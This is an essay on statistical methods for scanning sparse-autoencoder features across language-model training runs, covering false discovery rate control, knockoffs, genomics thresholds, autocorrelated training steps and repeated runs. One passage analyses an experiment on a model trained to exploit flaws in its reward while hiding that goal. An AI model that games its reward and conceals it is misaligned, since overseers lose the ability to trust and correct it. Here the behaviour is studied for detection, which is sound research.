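BH is stricter than necessary when many features really changed, because it allows for false discoveries as if all m features were unchanged. Storey's q-value instead uses an estimate of how many are unchanged. The p-values of unchanged features spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of changed features cluster near 0, so nearly all p-values above 0.5 should come from unchanged features. The table has four of these. Unchanged features should have about as many p-values below 0.5 as above it, which suggests that eight of the ten features are unchanged. The q-value at rank i is then 8 × p/i, or the lowest such value at a later rank if that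 is smaller. Five features have q-values of at most 0.05 and would be reported. Ten tests are far too few to estimate the unchanged share reliably, but a scan of thousands of features has plenty.

| Procedure | What it limits | Dependence allowed between features | Reported in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | family-wise error rate | any | 1 |
| Holm | family-wise error rate | any | 2 |
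| Benjamini-Hochberg | FDR | none, or positive | 4 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | FDR | any | 1 |
| Storey's q-value | FDR, for a large number of tests | weak | 5 |

"Positive" dependence means, roughly, that a higher p-value for one unchanged feature never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. *The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the usual examples, which are independent p-values and one-sided tests on normally distributed scores with no negative correlations. A scan for both rises and falls uses two-sided tests, and some SAE features replace each other, so this guarantee may not apply. Dependence is "weak" if its effect fades as the number of features grows. This holds when related features form small clusters, but not when a disturbance moves half the features at once.

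In a scan of 262,000 features, BH's advantage over Bonferroni depends on how many features change. If 1,000 features pass, the BH limit on p-values is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. With 25 independent steps, a feature needs a correlation of 0.68 to meet that limit, compared with 0.75 under Benjamini-Yekutieli and 0.84 under Bonferroni. If only one feature changed, its p-value would have to meet almost the same threshold under BH as under Bonferroni.

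All these guarantees also require correct p-values. If the calculation treats dependent rollouts as independent, or the null distribution is wrong for some other reason, the p-values will be wrong and the procedures will not fix them.

### Many false discoveries at once

An FDR of 10 percent means that a tenth of the list is false on average, over many hypothetical repetitions of the scan. A single list can be much worse, though people often read the figure as a guarantee that at most a tenth of their list is false.

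Ramdas constructs a case with ten real effects and 90 null features that always share one p-value. BH at a level of 0.10 reports the ten real effects every time, and in nine analyses out of ten it reports nothing else. In the remaining one, the shared p-value falls below 0.10 and BH reports all 90 null features too, so 90 percent of the list is false. The FDR is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is within the 0.10 limit that BH guarantees.

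SAE features can behave similarly, because several often respond to the same text. For example, if the late Diplomacy games contained more imperial talk by chance, all the features in the Napoleon group would rise together. A reader might mistake their agreement for confirmation, even though the same chance difference caused every rise.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) develops error control for this kind of data, using SAE features to compare answers to open-ended survey questions. It limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 1, this probability is the family-wise error rate. With k = 5, a researcher accepts up to four false discoveries and limits the probability of five or more to 5 percent.

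To find the cutoff, Carlson's method measures how far each respondent is from the average on every feature, multiplies each respondent's deviations by a single random number, and recomputes every feature's score. Using the same number for all of a respondent's features keeps related features related. The method repeats this many times to see how high the fifth-largest score gets by chance, and sets the cutoff at the value that score exceeds only 5 percent of the time. It can then repeat the calculation on the remaining features to find more.

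Carlson applied this to an experiment in which some participants read an explanation of inflation that blamed pent-up demand. The data covered 758 people and 5,420 features. Carlson found 97 differences between the groups with Bonferroni, 106 with the new method at k = 1, and 162 at k = 5. In a second experiment, about news articles, raising k from 1 to 5 increased the number from 3 to 17.

The same result can limit the false share of a single list. Suppose the goal is at most a 5 percent probability that more than a tenth of the list is false. Starting from the 162 features with up to four false ones, Carlson's rule allows adding the 13 next-best features. Even if all 13 are false, the list has 17 false features out of 175, or 9.7 percent. For a safety team that will scan a run once and act on the list, this guarantee is more useful than one about the average over hypothetical scans. However,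 the theory requires a small k, a large sample and independent respondents, and games from a single training run fit the independence condition less well than survey participants do.

### How genomics set its thresholds

Geneticists had the same problem in two kinds of study and chose different error rates. In a genome-wide association study, they compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of places where DNA commonly varies. Many links between genes and diseases reported before these studies had failed to replicate, so geneticists prioritized avoiding false discoveries.

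The usual threshold in genome-wide association studies is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace it to an early proposal that assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each. Testing both versions of every variant makes a million tests, and 0.05 divided by a million is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Those assumptions are obsolete, but the threshold is still used, partly because later estimates were close to it. One estimate, from densely mapped regions, was 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA. The whole genome has about 6,000 stretches of that length, which makes 900,000 tests and a threshold of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

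Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated a significance threshold by shuffling case labels. They took people who had not been selected for any disease, randomly labeled half of them "cases", tested about 359,000 variants and recorded the smallest p-value. They repeated this 10,000 times. In 5 percent of the repetitions, the smallest p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is the Bonferroni threshold for 228,000 tests. The effective number of tests was smaller than the number of variants because people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. They then extrapolated to all common variation in the genome and got a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

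The same method would work for a scan of a training run. We would shuffle the step labels, recompute every feature's p-value, record the smallest, repeat, and use the 5th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold. This limits the family-wise error rate while taking advantage of the correlation between features. *Contribution of copy number variants to schizophrenia in East Asian populations* used shuffling to get a threshold of 6.88 × 10⁻⁵ for roughly 2,100 genes, about three times as lenient as Bonferroni. The shuffle is valid only if rollouts from different steps would be interchangeable if there were no trend. Estimating the effective number of tests directly from the correlations is a risky shortcut. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto tried it, they got 33,000 instead of 228,000, which would have let in far too many false discoveries.

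They also argue that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, even if a study measures only part of it. If someone tests a single randomly chosen variant and gets p = 0.05, there is formally nothing to correct, but the variant is still very unlikely to matter. The same applies to features. Suppose one feature in 1,000 really changed, and a test detects 80 percent of real changes. Among 1,000 features, a cutoff of 0.05 then yields 0.8 real changes and 50 false ones on average, so a feature that passes has less than a 2 percent chance of having really changed, whether the researcher tests one feature or all of them.

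Language models have no standard significance threshold like the 5 × 10⁻⁸ used in genetics, and probably can't have one. Studies of one human population share the same genome, but every SAE has its own features, and their correlations depend on the text. Even in genetics the threshold is not universal. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* calculated 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for its data, and *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* (Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues, 2014) argues that sequencing needs a new threshold because it includes rare variants.

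Studies of gene expression, which measure how active each gene is, took the opposite approach. Early samples were small, sometimes only 30 people, according to *Gene expression in large pedigrees*, and researchers expected many genes to differ between conditions. In *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, Storey and Tibshirani (2003) reanalyzed a comparison of two types of hereditary breast tumor. The original researchers had used a cutoff of 0.001 to select 51 of 3,226 genes, then tightened it to 0.0001 and kept only 9 to 11. Storey and Tibshirani estimated from the p-values of 3,170 genes that at least 33 percent, or more than 1,000 genes, differed between the tumor types, so a method that avoids every false discovery would miss nearly all of them.

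The choice of procedure can greatly change the result when many effects are real. In one experiment with 20,558 tests, reported in *Literature aided determination of data quality and statistical significance threshold*, Bonferroni found 32 genes at an error rate of 0.1, a shuffling method found 95, BH found 3,827 and Storey's method found 5,955. Storey's method found more than the 5,001 genes with p below 0.05 because, with so many real effects, even a cutoff above 0.05 can keep the share of false discoveries low. The choice matters less when real effects are rare. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2005) reported in *Power and type I error rate of false discovery rate approaches* that Storey's method detected only slightly more than Bonferroni in simulated data for finding disease genes.

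Training scans can resemble either case. A run that teaches a model a new game probably changes thousands of features, so controlling the FDR makes sense. Only a few features may change between two late checkpoints of a finished assistant, and BH will then be nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

### Fake features as controls

Knockoffs are another way to control the FDR, and they don't need a p-value for each feature. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same statistical relationship to the other features as the original. The researcher generates it without using the outcome of interest, so it contains no information about the outcome that the real features don't.

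The researcher gives a model both the originals and the knockoffs and lets it predict the outcome. Each feature gets a score W, the weight the model puts on the original minus the weight it puts on the copy, ignoring the signs of the weights. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the model has no reason to prefer the original, and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The procedure picks the smallest cutoff t at which

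(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and reports the features with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on a small Pythia model. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, made one set of knockoffs, and selected 129 features at an FDR of 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 features had an equally large negative score.

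Using an explicit null comparison is a real advance over picking features that look interesting. But several of Enkhbayar's conclusions go too far.

The 512 features are only 1.6 percent of the dictionary. Filtering by activity doesn't bias the test, because the filter ignores whether the sentences are positive or negative. But Enkhbayar admits that it may miss rare features. In a safety scan, those may be the important ones. The method also needs more observations than features, so with 900 games it could test fewer than 900 of the 262,000 Diplomacy features.

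The FDR guarantee is also uncertain because it requires knockoffs that match the full joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations. SAE features are zero most of the time and occasionally large, while a normal variable is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. This difference in shape could bias the model toward the original or the copy. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that error control is only approximate for knockoffs that match only estimated averages and correlations. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but promises control without any assumption of normality in the introduction.

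Even with perfect knockoffs, it would be wrong to report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", as Enkhbayar suggests. The 10 percent is an average, as in Ramdas's example.

Enkhbayar's most serious mistake is calling the other 75 percent of the features noise or spurious correlations. A feature can miss the cutoff because its effect is small, the sample is too small, or another feature carries the same information. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond the others, so if two features both track praise, the model may use one and ignore the other. The scores also provide weak evidence that some features were missed. If all 383 unselected features were useless, negative scores should be at least as common as positive ones, since the selection removed only large positive scores. But 203 were positive and at most 180 were negative. This gap could be due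 to chance, but it doesn't support the claim that all the unselected features are noise.

Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features' scores were 5.4 times as large as the others'. This ratio is not independent evidence, because the procedure selected those features for having large scores. The prediction accuracy of 77.4 percent was measured on the same sentences used to fit the model.

Another set of random knockoffs might have produced a different list. *Network knockoffs* (2026) describes this as a drawback of the standard procedure and combines the results of many draws. Ramdas shows the variation using 256 sets of knockoffs for one simulated data set with 24 features, eight of them real. Some features were selected consistently, and others depended on the draw. One useless feature also did well across many draws because it happened to be correlated with the outcome in that data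 set. Repeated draws can show which selections are unstable, but they can't correct for a chance correlation in the data.

Reporting how often each feature was selected can break the error guarantee. In Ramdas's earlier example, suppose that 12 of 120 reanalyses include all 90 null features. Each null feature then has a selection frequency of 0.1. These frequencies add up to 9, compared with 10 for the ten real effects, so null features make up nearly half of the total. Ramdas instead divides each selection by the length of the list it came from before averaging, which brings the null share back down to 9 percent.

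### Choices that nobody counted

The decisions researchers make before computing a p-value can affect the result as much as a random draw. Ramdas reanalyzed a leukemia data set, with 7,129 measurements of gene activity from 38 patients, in 120 reasonable ways. The analyses differed in how they treated weak measurements, which test they used and which patients they left out, but all used BH at the same level. The number of discoveries ranged from 178 to 951, and only 66 measurements were discoveries in all 120 analyses. About 51 percent of the most consistent group of findings were confirmed in 34 other patients, compared with 5.5 percent of the least consistent group.

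In an independent researcher's experiment with an SAE, the result depended on one such choice. The model was an open copy of one that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward while hiding this goal. The researcher compared 65,536 features across 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, in which one answer concealed the goal and the other confessed it. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Forty-three features passed when the researcher averaged the model's activations over the answer alone, but the effect disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation.

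This doesn't mean that the 43 features were false discoveries. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so including the prompt in the average shrinks the difference between them. The published code also uses an unpaired test, although the description specifies a paired one. An unpaired test treats differences between prompts as noise, which could hide a real effect when the average includes the prompts. One of the five features listed as passing Bonferroni is also there by mistake, because its p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ is above the threshold.

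Still, the correction covered 65,536 features but only one of the two ways of averaging. Counting both would have lowered the threshold to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The strongest feature, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁰, would have passed easily, while another, at 3.95 × 10⁻⁷, would have just failed. It is much harder to count the layers, text lengths, scoring rules and datasets that a researcher tried and forgot, or would have tried if the first result had been disappointing. Researchers can avoid that problem by fixing the analysis before looking at the results, or by testing the flagged features once on confirmation data.

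## Why can training steps not be counted as independent observations?

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how many independent observations a training run provides. Counting the 25 steps of the Diplomacy run as 25 observations overstates that number, because each checkpoint is the previous one with a small update. If a feature is unusually active at step 10, it will probably still be at step 11. This correlation between a series and its own earlier values is called autocorrelation. It makes each new step less informative than an independent observation, and it can make a feature that drifts randomly look as if it has a trend.

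If every update nudges a feature up or down at random and the nudges add up, the feature follows a random walk. The walk has no built-in direction, so another run would be as likely to end lower as higher. But a single walk can drift far from its starting point and stay there, and over 25 steps this often looks like a steady rise or fall.

### Nonsense correlations

Economists and statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation over the 46 years was 0.95. The usual test put the odds against such a result at many millions to one, but the test was wrong because it treated the years as independent draws. Yule thought the correlation was a fluke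 that would disappear in a much longer record.

Yule then built unrelated series from random numbers and correlated them in samples of ten observations. When the values in each series were independent, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicted. For random walks, the standard deviation was 0.51. Yule also made smoother series, in which the changes were autocorrelated too, so a rising series tended to keep rising. For these series, 58 percent of the correlations were beyond ±0.8, and more than a third were beyond ±0.9.

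The smoother series may represent training better. Yan and colleagues trained their Diplomacy model with Adam, an optimizer that blends each correction with recent ones, so successive changes to the model are related.

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long. A test that should find a relationship in only 5 percent of such pairs found one in about three quarters. They estimated that the t-value would have to reach 11.2, instead of the usual 2, to keep the error rate at 5 percent.

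A scan for trends correlates each feature with time. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) examined this case by fitting straight lines to random walks with no trend. On average, the line accounted for about 44 percent of the variation, however long the series was. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.66, which would have a p-value of 0.0003 if it came from 25 independent steps.

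Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve the problem of dependence between training steps. About three quarters of trendless random walks have a correlation with time beyond ±0.40, the usual cutoff for 25 steps. About a quarter are beyond ±0.84, the Bonferroni cutoff for a scan of 262,000 features. If every feature were a random walk, about 65,000 would pass the Bonferroni cutoff, which is meant to limit the chance of even one false discovery to 5 percent.

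Saving more checkpoints makes random drift more likely to look like a significant trend. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, show that the ordinary t-value for a trend fitted to a random walk grows with the square root of the number of observations. A walk with four times as many observations therefore has a t-value about twice as high, though it has no more of a trend.

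Real features are probably not pure random walks. Training may pull a feature back when it wanders too far, and measurement noise partly hides the wandering. The size of the problem depends on the strength of the autocorrelation.

### How many observations are 25 steps worth?

Let φ be the correlation between neighboring values, and suppose that the dependence fades steadily, to φ² at two steps apart, φ³ at three, and so on. In a long series, the variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent values by a factor of

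(1 + φ) / (1 − φ).

The same factor applies approximately to the slope of a line fitted against time. Dividing the number of steps by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the steps do. The table applies this calculation to a feature whose correlation with training step is 0.70.

| φ | Variance factor | Effective number of steps | p-value |
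|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 16.7 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.3 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2.8 | too few steps to test |

When φ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes one that would be barely significant if only that feature were tested.

The factor above is a special case of a formula that Granger and Newbold quote for two unrelated series. If the series have autocorrelations φ and φ*, the variance of the correlation between them grows by a factor of (1 + φφ*) / (1 − φφ*). Training step goes up by one each time, so it is about as smooth as a series can be, and setting φ* to 1 gives (1 + φ) / (1 − φ). When both autocorrelations are 0.9, the average squared correlation between unrelated series of 20 observations is 0.47.

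We have to estimate φ, which is hard with 25 steps. A real trend makes neighboring values similar, so we have to remove it before estimating φ. But fitting a line to a random walk also removes much of the wandering. Nelson and Kang found that the residuals had only about 14 percent as much variation as the original series. Even in milder cases, the estimate tends to be too low. If the true φ is 0.5, the average estimate from 25 steps after removing a fitted line is about 0.34, which lowers the variance factor from 3 to 2.

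The residuals can also mislead. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981), Nelson and Kang showed that removing a fitted line from a random walk leaves residuals that appear to cycle, with a period of 0.83 times the length of the series. In a 25-step run, that would be a cycle of about 21 steps, which someone could easily mistake for a habit the model picked up and then lost.

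### How many observations are 900 games worth?

The 900 games in the Diplomacy scan are not independent observations, because a single version of the model played all 36 games from a given step. If that version happened to use a lot of imperial talk, it did so in many of the 36 games.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. Here it is the share of the variation around the trend that games from the same step have in common. With m games per step, the variance of the estimated trend is larger than for independent games by a factor called the design effect:

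1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 36 games per step and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.1 = 4.5, so the 900 games provide as much information as 200 independent ones. If the ICC were 1, all games from the same step would have the same value for this feature, and the 900 games would provide only as much information as 25 independent ones.

The design effect assumes that the deviations of different steps are unrelated. If they are autocorrelated with φ = 0.5, the shared tenth of the variance counts three times as much, while the other nine tenths still average out over the 36 games. The factor becomes

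36 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 / 36) = 11.7,

which leaves about 77 effective games. A correlation of 0.18 between single games and training step shows how much this matters:

| Assumption | Effective number of games | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 games are independent | 900 | 0.00000005 |
| Games from the same step are similar (ICC 0.1) | 200 | 0.01 |
| Neighboring steps are also similar (φ = 0.5) | 77 | 0.12 |

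The first p-value would pass a Bonferroni correction for 262,000 features, while the last would be unremarkable even in a test of one feature. The ICC of 0.1 is only an illustration. The true value will differ between features, but 900 games are enough to estimate it.

The Diplomacy games are also grouped within each step. Yan and colleagues sampled six groups of six games from each step, and all games in a group used the same random seed for the other players. If the correlation were 0.2 between games in the same group and 0.1 between games in different groups of the same step, the design effect would be 1 + 5 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5 instead of 4.5.

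The ICC can be far higher than 0.1. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports fine-tuning several pretrained models many times each and attributes 89.9 percent of the variance in the outcome to the pretraining seed. The reported statistics imply 98 fine-tuned models from seven pretraining runs, or 14 per run. The design effect is then 1 + 13 × 0.899 = 12.7, so for a question about pretraining, the 98 models provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

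### Whether the model changed, and whether training caused it

More rollouts do help determine whether two particular checkpoints behave differently. The two models are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and shows how to reduce their effect. Giving both models the same questions removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically need to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable without these measures, and by only 2 to 4 points with both.

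A scan can use the same design if the developers have kept the checkpoints. The developers can give an early and a late checkpoint the same prompts, generate several answers to each, and compare the feature's values on each prompt. Training rollouts are less suitable because the prompts or game situations may differ from step to step.

Wang also warns against judging a difference between models by how steady a training curve looks. If every point on the curve comes from the same questions, the fluctuations show only prediction noise. One model could stay ahead of another at every checkpoint because those questions happen to suit it.

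None of this shows that training pushes models in this direction in general. For that question, one run is one observation. Suppose a feature rises by 2 units during a run, and there are so many rollouts that the standard error of this difference is only 0.1. The two checkpoints differ by 20 standard errors, so they almost certainly behave differently. But if the change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error for the average effect of training is

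√(2² + 0.1²) ≈ 2.0,

and the observed rise is only one standard error from zero. Quadrupling the rollouts would reduce the 0.1 to 0.05 and leave the 2.0 almost unchanged. Worse, a single run gives no direct estimate of how much runs vary.

This happened in a reinforcement learning experiment in *Why2Speak* (2026). The researchers trained a model with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured a "dependence gap" by comparing each trained model's behavior with perturbed controls. Every run gave a statistically significant result on its own. But with the reward for accuracy, the three gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so someone who had seen only the second run would have reported a significant effect in the opposite direction from the other two. Treating each run as one observation gives an average gap of about 0.03 and a p-value of 0.64. With the reward for faithfulness,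 the gaps were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.03.

### How much do training runs differ?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public comparison of pretraining runs. It compares language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and the makeup of the training batches.

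Training followed a broadly very similar course across seeds. Accuracy began to improve at about the same step, and linguistic information appeared in the models' activations on the same schedule. The exceptions were two of the ten models of the largest size, which had sudden jumps in training loss and lost accuracy. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting one of these exceptions.

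Models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but did not always choose the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' choices on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which settled at about 0.5 between seeds, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot, although the researchers suspect that poor benchmarks were responsible. This matters for scans because a single feature is much more like a single answer than an overall accuracy score.

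*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in some of the same models. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning changed at similar stages across seeds, except in one of the two failed runs.

How much training runs differ depends on what is measured. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed, while their ability to predict Wikipedia text was relatively stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the length of their reasoning hardly differed, but the share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3 to 41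 percent. A scan of one run could have flagged this omission as a clear effect of the training data.

Reinforcement learning can also give consistent results across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares ways of choosing tests for training models to write code, using three seeds per condition. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. A trade-off between two kinds of failure appeared at both sizes and with every seed. I expect features tied closely to the reward to be similarly consistent, and features that the reward barely affects to vary more.

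Training a large model ten times is expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to estimate how much scores vary between runs. They trained models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and measured how much each model's scores fluctuated between its last checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, accuracy varied by 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a run. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for runs that differed in initial weights and 0.86 for runs that differed in data order.

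This is useful for identifying noisy measurements, but checkpoints still can't be counted as separate runs. A high R² means the two kinds of noise rise and fall together across benchmarks, but they could still differ in size. Heineman and colleagues also assumed that checkpoint scores are independent when they calculated how many checkpoints to use. If neighboring scores are similar, a few checkpoints from the end of a run will understate the noise. Nobody has shown that the relationship holds for SAE features.

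### Causes that many features share

Autocorrelation can produce an apparent trend without any real cause. A trend can also have a real cause that has little to do with what the training was meant to teach, and such a cause often changes many features at once.

The learning rate controls the size of each update. Developers usually raise it at the start of training and then lower it gradually. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the models' internal representations of language moved between consecutive checkpoints. The movement roughly followed this schedule, peaking near step 2,000, when the learning rate stopped rising, and then declining. Any two quantities that depend on the size of the updates will therefore correlate with each other and with time. Repeating the run with the same schedule would reproduce the correlation, so only a run with a different schedule could show that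 the schedule caused it.

The order of the training data may also produce a trend. If the late batches contain more legal text, features for legal language may rise late in training and then fall again. A second run with new initial weights but the same data order could show the same rise, and a researcher might take this as confirmation, so changing both is safer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss over five runs of each kind: 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to estimate these figures precisely, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation.

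The two sources can also interact. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* combined the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds in 90 new pairings. A seed's original performance barely predicted how well its weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. A run can therefore do unusually well even if neither its initial weights nor its data order tends to do well in other pairings.

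Output length is another shared cause, because longer outputs inflate the Diplomacy scan's sums. Dividing by length helps, but it can hide a real change. If training teaches a model to add a long apology to each answer, the apology itself makes the answers longer, so adjusting for length could remove part of the effect. It is better to report the trend both with and without the adjustment.

### Why shuffling the steps is invalid

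The previous section described how to set a threshold by shuffling the step labels and recomputing every correlation. Shuffling the labels of all 900 games separates games from the same step. Shuffling whole steps keeps those games together but separates neighboring steps. Either way, the shuffled data lack the dependence that produced the false trends, so the threshold is too low.

With 25 steps, a 5 percent threshold from shuffling would be about 0.40, the same cutoff that three quarters of random walks pass.

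Block permutation keeps short stretches of training intact. For example, we could cut the 25 steps into five blocks of five and shuffle the blocks. This preserves most of the autocorrelation if it fades within a few steps. But it fails for a random walk, where even distant steps are related, because moving the blocks creates jumps that a real walk would not have. Five blocks also have only 120 possible orders. Since a perfect rise and a perfect fall are equally extreme, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, which is too large for any single feature to pass a Bonferroni threshold. We can still use the strongest correlation in each shuffle to set a threshold, as in the previous section, but 120 orders give only a coarse one.

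A time-shift surrogate shifts one series relative to the other, keeping the order within each and moving values that pass the end back to the beginning. With 25 steps there are 25 possible positions, including the original, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.04. The method also assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout. A feature that drifts upward ends much higher than it began, so the shift creates a large jump where the end of training meets the start.

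Neuroscientists use controls of this kind because a neuron's activity can drift during a recording session while the animal's behavior slowly changes, which produces nonsense correlations between the two. Another control compares the neuron's activity with behavior from a different session, which can't be connected to it. If the activity correlates as strongly with behavior from other sessions as with behavior from its own, the original correlation is weak evidence of a real connection.

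This control can't be used directly in a scan for trends, because every run has the same step numbers. A scan for features that follow the reward could compare each feature with reward curves from other runs. But if the reward rises smoothly in every run, the curves will be nearly interchangeable, and even a feature that truly responds to reward will fail the test.

### Statistical corrections

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous step. We can then test whether the average change is zero. This works well for a random walk because the changes are independent. When Granger and Newbold used changes instead of levels, the share of random-walk pairs that their test wrongly linked fell from 76 percent to 8 percent. They also cite a study of British consumption in which differencing lowered the adjusted R² from 0.99 to −0.03.

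Differencing can hide a real trend. Suppose a feature rises by 0.15 standard deviations of its measurement noise at each of 25 steps. Fitting a line to the levels gives a t-value of about 5.4 if the noise is independent. Testing the average change instead gives a t-value of only about 0.5, because each difference contains the noise of two measurements and the average depends only on the first and last values. Granger and Newbold recommend analyzing both levels and changes, and warn that differencing is not a universal solution.

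Prewhitening subtracts only a fraction, φ, of the previous value from each observation. The researcher estimates φ, applies the same transformation to time, and then tests for a trend. McCallum studied relationships between wandering series, and argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that an iterated version, the Cochrane-Orcutt procedure, brings error rates close to the intended level. Nelson and Kang instead fitted lines against time, as these scans do, and found that the same kind of correction only partly removed the bias toward finding a trend. In that case, φ is estimated from residuals that have already lost much of the wandering.

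The Mann-Kendall test uses only the direction of change. It compares every pair of steps, counts how many times the later value is higher, and subtracts the number of times it is lower. With 25 steps there are 300 pairs. If 220 are rises and 80 are falls, the difference is 140. For independent values its variance would be

25 × 24 × 55 / 18 ≈ 1,833,

so the standard deviation is 42.8 and the p-value is about 0.001. The modified Mann-Kendall test multiplies this variance by a factor estimated from the autocorrelation of the ranks. If the factor is 3, the p-value rises to 0.06. Using ranks protects the test from a few extreme values, but its correction also depends on an autocorrelation estimated from a short, detrended series.

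Phillips and colleagues studied t-tests with standard errors meant to correct for autocorrelation. With the most common type, the t-value for a random walk still grows without limit as the series gets longer, though more slowly. A second type estimates the error using a fixed fraction of the series. It controls false discoveries in long series, but only with special critical values. The usual values produced false trends in roughly three quarters or more of the simulated 200-step walks. Fitting many flexible curves instead of one line made all of the tests unreliable again, so a scan for several shapes of trend may need a stricter threshold than a scan for straight lines alone.

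A mixed model treats the grouping of the rollouts explicitly. For one run, it can take the form

score = a + b × step + u + e,

where b is the trend, u is a random deviation shared by all rollouts from one step, and e is the deviation of a single rollout. This corrects for the similarity of games from the same step. The standard version assumes that the u's of different steps are independent, so a researcher has to add autocorrelation to the model if the feature wanders. Even then, the model can't tell a trend that training would produce again from a slow drift that happened once.

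### Repeating the run

With several runs, we can let the slope b differ between runs and test whether its average is zero. A simple way is to fit one slope per run and do a t-test on the slopes. Autocorrelation within a run doesn't invalidate this test, because each run contributes only one number. It does make the slopes vary more, but the test accounts for that.

The difficulty is the number of runs required. If a feature has no tendency to rise or fall, the probability that it moves in the same direction in all of R runs is 2/2ᴿ, which is 0.03 for six runs. A Bonferroni correction for 262,000 features would take 24 runs. Scanning one run and testing only the flagged features in new runs takes far fewer. With 20 flagged features, ten new runs would be enough, if the direction seen in the first run is treated only as a hypothesis and the test remains two-sided. A t-test needs fewer runs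 if the slopes are similar in size, but with so few runs it relies on the slopes being roughly normally distributed.

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The Greek fine-tuning project estimated that it would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Few developers can afford that many runs of a large model. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one set of experiments on 3-billion-parameter models used about a trillion tokens, so the researchers repeated only their most important configuration, with three seeds. The main effect had the same direction in all three, but a secondary effect, on how well the model retrieved text word for word, appeared in only two.

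Small models can substitute for large ones and take less compute to train. Van der Wal and colleagues report that several measures of linguistic information followed similar paths in small and large models, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, are unreliable because the correlations are calculated across many checkpoints of smooth training curves. It is more convincing that the curves turn at about the same steps at every model size. However, these measures cover broad linguistic abilities, and an unusual behavior in a large model may have no counterpart in a small one.

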